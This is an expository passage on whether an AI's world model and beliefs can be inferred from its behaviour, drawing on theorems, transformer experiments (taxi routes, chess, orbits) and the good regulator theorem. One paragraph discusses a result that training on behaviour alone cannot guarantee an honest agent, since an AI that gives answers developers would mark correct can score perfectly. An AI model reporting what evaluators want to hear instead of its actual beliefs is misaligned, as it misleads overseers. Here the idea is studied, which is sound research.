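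These limits apply to an evaluator who has to extrapolate. If the evaluator can test the AI on a realistic patient taking the second drug before anyone relies on its answer, they can see which treatment it picks. Richens and Everitt's theorem can recover much more because it assumes access to the agent's decisions under every change.

### An AI's view of harm and fairness

Some beliefs that matter for safety are counterfactual, and knowing which treatment the AI would choose at every blood pressure would not be enough to determine them. Bellot and colleagues consider, for example, an AI's beliefs about whether its decisions are fair or do harm.

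By the definition they use, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to another group. Suppose a decision turns out well for 70% of the people in one group. The AI may believe that it would have turned out well for anywhere from none to all of those people had they belonged to the other group, which is a change of between −70 and +30 percentage points. This range always includes zero, so behaviour in the original environment can never show that the AI considers its decision unfair. The range is also always 100 points wide, so that behaviour can't show that the AI considers the decision even approximately fair.

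A decision harms someone, on their definition, if that person would have been better off under a default decision. In the original patient population, treatment 0 cures 40% and treatment 1 cures 60%. From these rates alone, the AI could believe that treatment 1 cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured, and so harms nobody. It could equally believe that the two treatments cure entirely different people, so that treatment 1 harms 40% of patients.

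The introduction to the paper puts harm and fairness together as things that provably cannot be inferred from behaviour. For harm, this is too strong. If the default cured 90% of patients and the AI's choice cured 30%, a grounded AI would have to believe that it was harming at least 60% of them. (The bounds printed in the paper seem to belong to a different quantity, since they would put the harm at 100% when both decisions always succeed. The figures here follow from the paper's definition.)

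An evaluator could instead try to train the AI to report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about the measurements but not about whether the sun was shining. An AI that reports its own beliefs and one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct can both get full marks in training but give different answers about the sunshine. The theorem does not rule out the possibility that such training usually works.

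## What behavioural tests have found in trained sequence models

The theorems so far assume something about an agent and derive what its behaviour must reveal. Researchers can assume little about a trained neural network in advance, so they have compared the behaviour of such networks with worlds whose rules they know exactly. Most of the networks are *transformers*, the type behind today's language models. They learn to continue sequences. Given the opening moves of a game or the first turns of a taxi ride, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move. In most of these worlds, every transition probability is 0 or 1, so a complete world model amounts to knowing which moves are possible in each state and where they lead.

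### Why legal moves prove little

The simplest test counts how often the network's most likely next move is legal, across many histories. Suppose the corridor has walls at both ends, moves never fail, and the robot may also stay where it is. Then the only illegal moves are left from cell 1 and right from cell 5. A program that always outputs "stay" would get a perfect score without tracking the robot's position.

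Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a network has recovered a game's rules completely if its predictions separate legal from illegal moves after every possible history. A network that is nearly right at each step, however, may have recovered very little of them. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99% of positions.

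Sequences of moves can distinguish states that single moves cannot. The same three moves are legal from cells 2, 3 and 4 of the walled corridor, but the robot can move right three times in a row from cell 2, only twice from cell 3 and only once from cell 4. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalises this. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, provided that states no continuation can distinguish are counted as one. This is the deterministic counterpart of the predictive state.

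Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this criterion. In both, the network counts as allowing a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%.

The *compression test* takes two histories that end in the same state, samples continuations from the network after one, and checks whether the network also allows them after the other. The network should allow the same continuations after both, so the pair fails if even a single move is allowed after one but not the other. The *distinction test* takes histories that end in different states. Its precision is the share of differences in the network's output that match real differences between the states, and its recall is the share of real differences that appear in the output.

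An evaluator needs both tests. The program that drops discs at random passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride starts with its origin and destination, followed by compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes. The researchers also tested the networks by replacing each turn, with a set probability, by a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The last two columns of the table give the share of valid routes in this test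 at the stated probability.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. Quanta Magazine described the fragility of these Manhattan networks, though the experiment diverted the taxi rather than closing streets.

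Nearly every detour must have made its route invalid. The shortest-path training rides averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of rides that long contain no detour, which is close to the 69% of the network's routes that stayed valid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 rides from the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but it had to add impossible ones, such as a street labelled north-west that runs east, or flyovers across other streets. As a control, they took correct rides and randomly relabelled turns at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent. The control rules out random errors as the explanation, but not a systematic fault in something other than the map.

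The same contrast appeared in other models. Two networks for the board game Othello did equally well on older tests, but the one trained on championship games failed the compression test on most pairs, while the one trained on synthetic games did well. GPT-4, an older language model, solved every seating puzzle but passed only 21% of the compression tests.

### Chess games against an adversary

The 1% threshold in these tests is somewhat arbitrary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids it by considering only the network's top choice. It calls a network sound if that choice is legal after every legal history, so one counterexample refutes soundness.

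One search for counterexamples had a program play chess as White against the network. On each turn, the program picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The search covered 24 networks, one for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods, and used 1,000 openings for each network. None of the 24 was sound, although those trained on the three largest collections moved legally between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

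How bad a network looks depends heavily on who chooses the histories. For one trained on ten million random games, the results were:

| How White chooses its moves | Games in which the network makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The network's own top choice, replaced if illegal | 17% |
| The legal move the network considers least likely, as in the taxi detours | 52% |
| At random | 67% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

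The strategy borrowed from the taxi study did worse here than random play, so an evaluator who used only that strategy would have considerably underestimated how easily the network fails.

A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed much more robust, because the strongest attack succeeded in fewer than 40% of games. But those games began with openings from its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 20 random legal moves instead, the attack succeeded in 67% of games, and from 60 random moves in 86%. Competent players reach only a small share of the possible positions, and a network that imitates them tends to steer the game back to those positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data, even though the rules stay the same.

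These attacks settle whether a network is sound, but they are weaker evidence of how much chess it has learned, because a program that searches for gaps can find small ones. A success rate of 97% means that the program can reach a gap from almost every opening, but the gaps may still be small.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

Another approach is to look at what a network learns from new examples. Someone who knows the states of a world, and who sees a few examples of a new quantity that depends only on the state, should predict the same value for all histories that lead to the same state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, called an inductive-bias probe. They retrain a network many times, each time on a small set of such examples, and compare its predictions on new histories. The evaluator must be able to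 retrain the network but doesn't read its activations, as the word "probe" might suggest.

One test used the walled corridor with five cells. A transformer's top choice was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating histories that end in the same cell alike and 0.68 for separating histories that end in different cells, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

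In the result that attracted most attention, a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Vafa and colleagues retrained it to give the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, then had a program search for a formula that reproduced its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The search can recover Newton's law, and did so when a model received the true masses, positions and velocities.

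Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on rules of thumb that each suit one task. Their experiment with Othello hints at what these rules might be. They took a network whose original training had required only legal moves and retrained it to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal next moves correct.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

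If a world model is an approximation to the transition function, the planet network has a good one. These solar systems involve no actions, so the transition function gives only the next positions, and the network predicts them almost perfectly. The test found that the network lacks a particular way of calculating those positions, or at least the ability to reuse that calculation for a new purpose.

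*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why the planet network had not learned to work out forces. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and before training nothing indicated that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only partly from training. When Liu and colleagues used a linear function to read positions off the vectors it had learned for the bins, the R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

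New transformers trained on plain numbers failed in a different way. Small errors accumulated from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and networks trained this way predicted better than those with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

Even so, a network given 100 past positions didn't calculate forces precisely. From its activations, Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). Kepler likewise described orbits as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a force. When they gave the network only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so an evaluator who compared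 only predictions would have ranked it above the one that calculated forces more precisely.

This convincingly explains why the original network failed, but it is weaker evidence that transformers can discover physics. A planet's next position is roughly where it would be if it repeated its last step, plus a correction proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without calculating something close to the force, so the restriction supplies much of what the network would otherwise have to discover. The simulations were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of constant mass, so the force depended on distance alone. Because Liu and colleagues read the force from activations instead of repeating the retraining test, we don't know whether their networks would pass it.

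### Inside the taxi network

So a network can fail a test for Newton's model because it has Kepler's. The taxi network's failures looked more damaging because there is no plausible alternative to a street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network, which had failed half its compression tests and produced the impossible map.

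Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection to find a characteristic direction for it. The direction that best matched the current activations belonged to the taxi's true intersection 99.7% of the time. The network also uses this information. When they replaced one intersection's direction with another's, the next turn changed to suit the new location in 93% of test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The directions determined exactly which turns were legal at 99.4% of intersections. Simple probes also predicted which intersection a turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections excluded from their training.

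The network's ability to follow the streets is separate from its ability to head towards a destination. It has an internal encoding of the destination's direction. When this encoding was removed, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection. The failures therefore didn't come from misidentifying where the routes had ended, which would be the natural explanation for a failed compression test.

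### What fails instead

The faults arise later, as the network continues the ride. It has to fit 4,516 intersection directions mostly into 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap, and activity for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true intersection is usually the strongest, but it weakens sharply when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. If another intersection then becomes more active than the true one, the network may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

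The network had almost no practice in this situation. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go account for 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides behind the impossible map, and for 57% of the illegal moves that ended those rides. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what was happening in the activations:

- In 25%, a wrong intersection with an overlapping direction was the most active.
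- In 24%, the true intersection was still the most active, but others contributed enough to make an illegal turn likely.
- In 29%, the true signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection took over.
- In 16%, late in a ride, activity that normally leads the network to stop had set in, along with unusually strong stray activity.

Most of the rest were unlucky draws of moves to which the network gave almost no probability.

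A single forced turn on a detour didn't weaken the position signal any more than a turn the network had chosen. But repeated forced turns drove the taxi away from its destination, which made the ride long and left the taxi with far to go.

Beckmann and colleagues separated the two explanations with an experiment on the compression test. They fixed 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination.

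| Moves to the destination | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

Every row used the same routes, and the shared intersection could be identified from the activations in 419 of 420 cases. If the network had not encoded that two routes led to the same place, moving the destination closer would not have made those routes pass the test.

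The scoring rule also magnifies small faults. Each pair involves 30 continuations, and those to distant destinations are about 80 moves long, so a pair has about 2,400 chances to fail. If failures were independent, a rate of three in 10,000 moves would make half of all pairs fail. A network that scores 0.5 gets its location wrong far less than half the time.

### Repairing the position signal

To test whether a weak signal causes the failures, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened it by adding the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of map-drawing rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with adversarial detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. In a separate experiment, they removed the stray activity from states just before an illegal move and left the true signal unchanged. This reduced the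 probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The first repair gives the network its correct position, so it can't show that the network tracks its position reliably. It does show that the rest of the map works once the position is right, although 31% of the compression pairs still fail. Some of these may need a stronger or better-placed correction, but there could be other causes. For example, two sets of activations can represent the same intersection and still differ in ways that affect the rest of the ride.

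Whether the compression test gave a false negative depends on what one takes it to measure. It correctly showed that the network's long rides depart from the street map, but the conclusion that the network had no coherent map was wrong. Beckmann and colleagues would rather drop the question of whether a network has a world model and ask which of the necessary abilities it has, such as representing the streets, tracking its position and choosing a direction.

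For the networks trained on shortest paths, the pessimistic conclusion is much better supported. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other, and their probes for the next intersection were right 24% and 12% of the time. A differently fitted probe read position from the first network with 92% accuracy, but inserting that probe's directions seldom changed the next turn as it should have. Both networks had a working representation of compass direction, which may explain why they performed so well until they were diverted.

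The chess networks may resemble the random-walk taxi network more than one would expect from their scores. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from the last layer of each network. In one kind of attack on the Lichess network, the illegal move would have been legal on the board the probe read out in only 19% of cases. In the other 81%, the network made the move even though the last layer contained the information needed to reject it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted play no causal role in most of the networks. It is also possible that their probes found the board in a form the networks don't use, as the 92% probe did in the taxi network.

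### Different training, different scores

Training data has made the largest difference to the taxi scores. Training on random walks gave a compression score of 0.50, compared with 0.10 for shortest paths, presumably because predicting efficient routes requires little knowledge of the other streets. Changes to the training objective have had smaller and less consistent effects.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network on the random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This is meant to encourage the network to compress the history into a summary it can update step by step. They compared this with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several future turns, MTP and JTP. The detours were random, with a 75% probability at each turn.

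| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns (MTP) | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns (JTP) | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |

Teoh and colleagues' method scores best or equal best, but the table also weakens the case for the compression test. Vafa and colleagues had supported their tests by noting that networks with better scores handled detours better. In this table, MTP improved performance on detours by ten percentage points without improving compression, while JTP halved the compression score and still did slightly better on detours.

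The scores also depend on how the test is run. Beckmann and colleagues tested two of these networks with the original code and got compression scores of 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for the new objective. Success rates with adversarial detours were 77.5% and 78.5%, respectively. The new objective still has an advantage, but a much smaller one. The older, larger random-walk network scored 0.52 with the same code, so the difference between its original score of 0.50 and Teoh and colleagues' 0.65 doesn't show that ordinary training had improved.

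Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, used the harder shortest-path data. They warn that training a network to predict several turns ahead makes its internal states more similar for different routes that lead to the same future, even when the next legal turn differs. To counteract this, they also trained the network's predictions to match its internal states further along the real route. With eight turns, the compression score rose from 0.108 to 0.143 and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29. A network that treats more histories alike will tend to pass more compression tests and fail more distinction tests, so a gain in one score means little without the other.

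Balogh and Jelasity tried the most direct remedy, training chess networks to report the board as well as the next move. This made almost no difference to how often the attacks succeeded.

### What a pass or a failure supports

A high rate of legal next moves is very weak evidence of a world model, partly because a trivial program can achieve it. In the random-walk taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. When the network confuses two of them, a test of single moves misses the error because the next turn is usually legal anyway. In most cases, the network recovers its true position within five moves.

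A good compression score alone is also weak evidence of a world model. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a taxi network during training and found a compression score of 0.40 after only 200 steps, when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the streets. The score was this high because the network produced the same wrong continuations for both routes in a pair. It fell to zero as the network began to learn the legal turns, then rose to 0.48 by the end of training.

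Passing the distinction test is stronger evidence. To score 1.00 for recall and 0.99 for precision, the random-walk network had to correctly allow continuations after one history and exclude them after another. No program that ignores the state can do this. The score supports the information claim for histories like those in the test, but it doesn't support the internal claim on its own. A later examination of the network's internals was consistent with the information claim.

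One illegal move proves that a network's behaviour isn't sound, whatever researchers find in its activations. But the move could come from a wrong map, a weak position signal or an unfamiliar kind of ride, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which. A failed retraining test is weaker evidence that the network lacks a world model, because it shows only that a few examples didn't lead the network to the quantity the researchers had in mind.

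An evaluator can narrow down the cause of a failure from behaviour alone by making the task easier while keeping the histories fixed. With destinations 5 to 11 moves away, all 60 pairs of routes passed the compression test, over continuations typically 43 moves long. Since the same network also passed the distinction test, this is good behavioural evidence that it treats two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. However, researchers needed the network's activations to discover that overlapping directions cause the errors on longer rides, and to find a correction that reduces them.

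## Whether information in the policy amounts to a model inside the system

Researchers learned that the random-walk taxi network tracks its position by reading and editing its activations. An evaluator who can't look inside an agent may still want to conclude that there is a model in there. The recovery theorem suggests an argument with four steps:

1. The agent's policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error.
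2. The system produces the policy.
3. So the system contains information about the transition probabilities.
4. So some part of the system represents those probabilities, and the system uses that part to choose its actions.

The argument has four steps. The first is the theorem, with all its premises. The fourth, the claim that the system has a model inside it, doesn't follow from the other three. Harwood and colleagues connect this gap to the agent-like structure problem, an open question in the theory of agents about whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

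### Where the information comes from

There is a good argument for the third step. Suppose moves to the right from cell 3 succeed three times in ten in one corridor and seven times in ten in another, and each corridor has its own competent robot. The evaluator asks both robots the same questions about ten attempts, does the same arithmetic, and estimates success rates of 0.25 for the first corridor and 0.65 for the second. Since the evaluator did nothing differently, the difference must come from the robots' answers. The same argument doesn't work for probes, because researchers fit each probe to a particular network using labelled examples of its world. Richens and colleagues point out that this can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

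A robot's answers can depend on things outside the robot. A notice on the corridor wall might give the success rate of right moves from cell 3. A robot that can read the notice and do the arithmetic will bet correctly, even though its circuits could be identical in every corridor. The evaluator can check for this by putting up a false notice and seeing whether the robot's switching point moves. Similarly, if an agent consults an outside simulator before every bet, the evaluator can test its dependence on the simulator by cutting the connection.

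For agents built from language models, it is often unclear where the system ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Behavioural tests apply to the whole combination, so an accurate model recovered from one could be in the network's weights, in a file of notes or in a program that the harness runs.

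An agent of the kind Brooks had in mind would get nearly everything it needs by looking, but corridors don't usually have helpful notices. The third step therefore holds for a robot in a bare corridor with no outside help, but if there is a notice on the wall, it holds only for the robot and the notice together.

### A table of stored answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour because its designers have stored a reply to everything anyone could type in that time. The machine only looks up replies, and Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

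The robot's equivalent is a table with an opening move for every recovery bet. Like the look-up table mentioned near the start, it satisfies the first three steps perfectly. Whoever filled it in needed to know those probabilities, but the robot only looks up entries.

A common reply to Block is that the conversation table would be too big to exist. That reply doesn't work for the recovery bets. The corridor has 50 transitions, so with ten attempts and 11 thresholds the table has only 550 entries. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, tested with 50 attempts, needs 102,000 entries of one bit each, or about 13 kilobytes. (The robot also has to get back for each attempt, but a small table of routes takes care of that.)

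Size becomes a real obstacle when the agent has to accept any goal. Even if each goal has only two alternatives, the corridor has far more goals with a depth of 21 than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that does well on goals drawn at random from such a set can't have a stored answer for each. It must be working the answers out from something smaller. (The evaluator should leave out goals for which one answer is nearly always right, since a fixed habit would handle those.)

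The smaller thing inside the system need not be a list of transition probabilities. For example, the agent that moved the simulated arm had learned Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues had to solve equations to get a model of the arm from them.

A robot that looks up its answers in a table also behaves differently from one that stores p when the world changes. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, the robot opens left at thresholds 0 to 2 and right from 3 on. Suppose a repair to the floor raises p to 0.6, so that the robot should now open left at every threshold up to 5. The evaluator uses rewards to teach it the new answer at threshold 5 only. If the robot uses a table, only that entry changes, so it opens left at 5 but still opens right at 3 and 4, which no value of p could justify. If it stores p and calculates its answers, they change at 3 and 4 too.

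This test is useful, but a neural network would probably carry the new answer over to neighbouring thresholds anyway, because the questions look alike. The evidence would be more convincing if the robot's bets on unbroken runs, which look quite different, also shifted by the right amount.

### Different machines with the same behaviour

In 1956 Edward Moore analysed what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, some different machine would have produced the same record. The second machine could, for instance, copy the first until the experiment ends and then behave differently. A robot could likewise answer all the evaluator's bets as if p were 0.3 and change its answers afterwards.

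Knowing the machine's size helps in principle. If two machines with at most n internal states each ever behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs will reveal the difference. But a memory of just 100 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, so the guarantee has no practical use for a neural network.

Even unlimited testing wouldn't fully determine a system's internal states, because two machines can behave identically forever and still have different ones. Complete behaviour determines only the smallest machine that would produce it, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to be that machine.

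The psychologist John Anderson made a related argument in 1978, during a debate over whether mental images are more like pictures or sentences. He argued that any theory that pairs a representation with processes that operate on it can use a different representation and still predict the same behaviour. The new representation must keep the same distinctions, and each process must translate it back into the old form before doing what it did before. For example, one robot might store a 0.3 chance of success while another stores a 0.7 chance of failure and subtracts it from one whenever it places a bet. Anderson concluded that only physiological data could decide between pictures and sentences.

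Critics, among them the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, replied that psychologists have more to go on than inputs and outputs. Translation takes time, so the two theories should predict different response times unless someone adjusts the speeds of the processes to hide the difference, and a theory that needs such adjustments explains less. This is a reasonable reply for people, whose response times vary with the difficulty of a task. It helps less with a transformer, which does about the same amount of computation for each word whether the question is easy or hard. (If it writes out its reasoning first, the length of that reasoning may be informative.)

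Anderson's argument is a weaker objection to the fourth step than Block's. Anderson's rival theories all include a representation that carries the same information, and behaviour leaves open what form it takes. Block's table needs no representation of the probabilities.

### The good regulator theorem

Decades before the recovery theorem, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, announced a proof that would connect information in the policy to a model inside the system. They wrote that the proof changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that the brain, insofar as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

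Their theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on S and R. Suppose the system is the weather above the corridor, the regulator opens or shuts a skylight, and the outcome is a wet or dry floor. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

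The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome for each kind of weather. If a regulator sometimes shuts the skylight in the rain and sometimes leaves it open, the floor is sometimes dry and sometimes wet. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcome more predictable, so this regulator can't be optimal. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Without this randomness, its action is a function of the weather, R = h(S), and they count any regulator of this kind as a model of the system.

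A skylight nailed shut passes this test. The floor stays dry in all weather, so the entropy is zero, and "always shut" is still a function of the weather. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the nailed skylight is therefore a model of the weather. So is a hose that never stops running, because entropy doesn't measure whether anyone wants the outcome. Both Nayebi and Richens et al. criticise the theorem for admitting constant policies. Their own theorems avoid the problem by using many different bets. A robot that opens right whatever the threshold would lose some of the recovery bets almost every time.

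Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof also gives the regulator direct access to the state of the system, so a device that only repeats its input would qualify as a model. Wentworth extends the theorem to regulators that have only indirect evidence of the state, using expected utility in place of entropy. In this version, the simplest optimal regulator responds in the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the state of the system, as if it had worked out those probabilities and then discarded the observation. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for entropy and stresses that all of these theorems concern the relation between inputs and outputs. They allow any internal structure that produces the required behaviour.

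### A theorem about what an observer can say

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) respond to these difficulties by proving a different claim, that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 21 degrees and on when it falls to 19. The room warms by a degree a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. Once this cycle is running, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore say that a thermostat with its heater on "believes" the room is at 19 or 20. When a reading of 21 arrives, the heater goes off and the attributed belief changes to "20 or 21", which is consistent with the reading.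 In general, the belief attributed to each internal state is the set of environment states that can occur with it while regulation continues to succeed.

The theorem needs almost no assumptions (the version in the paper covers deterministic systems in discrete time), but the beliefs it lets us attribute to a system may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so its single belief is that the world is in one of the states where the doorstop is working, and that belief never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, but that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. Their result therefore proves the as-if claim for every good regulator, including trivial cases like the doorstop.

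*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives a more recent version, which uses the length of the shortest program that describes something. The more a regulator simplifies the output of the world it controls, the stronger the case for explanations in which the world and the regulator share a lot of information. This supports the third step of the argument, but the shared information can still be a table.

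### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's main repair goes further because it concerns what the regulator stores. The regulator now receives information in two rounds and has to act after the second, but between rounds it can keep only a summary of the first.

Suppose a night-shift robot tests the corridor and leaves a note for a day-shift robot, which has no other information about the corridor. The evaluator then offers the day robot one of Nayebi's lotteries. It can bet that the next move right from cell 3 will work, or take a ticket with a known chance of winning.

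If every ticket has a 50% chance, the note only needs to read "likely" or "unlikely". If the ticket can have any chance, two nights that lead to different probabilities need different notes, because a ticket with a chance between the two would call for opposite choices. If every extra detail also carries a penalty, the night robot will leave out whatever doesn't affect the probability, such as the order in which its attempts succeeded, so there will be exactly one note for each probability.

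Wentworth proves this in general under four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions. It receives information in a first round that it needs in a second. It stores no more of that information than it has to. And the second round can pose enough different problems that any difference in the probabilities of the system's possible states matters for at least one of them. The stored summary then corresponds one-to-one to those probabilities, given the information from the first round.

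This is an advance on Conant and Ashby because it specifies what a particular place must contain. But it assumes that there is such a place and that storage there is limited. A network with memory to spare could keep a complete record of the night, and then we could conclude only that someone could calculate the probability from that record. The notes could also be in any code, so an arbitrary word could replace "0.3" if the day robot responds to it correctly.

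Nayebi's theorem, described earlier, that merging histories lowers performance requires neither perfect decisions nor a minimal memory, so its conclusion is weaker. A further corollary adds a condition like Wentworth's, that an agent remembers only the distinctions the clear-cut bets require. If two such agents both approach zero regret on the same bets, their memories must match, apart from a relabelling. But Anderson's rival theories differ only by a relabelling, so the corollary can't distinguish between them.

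The case for an internal model is strongest when an agent has no outside help, handles far more goals than it could store answers for, and must carry information forward through a limited memory. Such an agent must contain something compact that reflects how its world works, and an internal model of some kind seems to me the best explanation. It isn't the only possible explanation, because a few well-chosen habits can also be compact.

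### Habits that look like plans

Neuroscientists have faced this problem with people and animals, and since 2011 many have used a *two-step task* to tell planning from habit. In a simple version, a subject presses button A or button B. Button A leads to the left room 70% of the time and to the right room 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. One room usually gives a reward and the other rarely does, and occasionally the rooms switch roles.

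The informative trials are those with an unlikely transition. Suppose the subject presses A, ends up in the right room and gets a reward. Simple habit strengthens the action that came before the reward, so a subject relying on it presses A again. A subject who plans with knowledge of the buttons will instead press B, because B is more likely to lead back to the right room. Psychologists call the first strategy *model-free* and the second *model-based*.

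In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed by simulation that a slightly richer habit can look like planning. This habit treats the result of the last trial as a cue and learns, from reward alone, which button tends to produce a reward after each cue.

| Result of the last trial | Simple habit | Planning | Habit that uses the result as a cue |
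|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, reward | A | A | A |
| Left room, no reward | B | B | B |
| Right room, reward | A | B | B |
| Right room, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. The richer habit isn't hard to learn either. Suppose that the good room gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, that swaps are rare, and that the subject starts by pressing at random. After a reward in the left room, pressing A brings a reward about 57% of the time and pressing B about 43%, so the subject will find the better button by ordinary trial and error.

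The habit contains some information about the buttons. If A and B had the opposite effects, the subject would have learned the opposite rules, so anyone who knows the task can tell from the rules which button usually leads to which room. But nothing in the habit predicts the next room or represents the 70%, so the internal claim is false here, even though the information claim is true in a modest way.

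An experimenter can distinguish planning from habit by secretly swapping the buttons' effects and letting the subject press them for a while with no rewards available. A planner can notice that A now leads to the right room and use this as soon as the rewards return. A subject acting from habit learns only from rewards, so it will keep using the old rules until they stop bringing rewards. Retraining the corridor robot on one bet and checking the others applies the same idea. Both tests can be done without access to the system's internals, but they require more than a record of good choices in a fixed world.

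### Inside an Othello network

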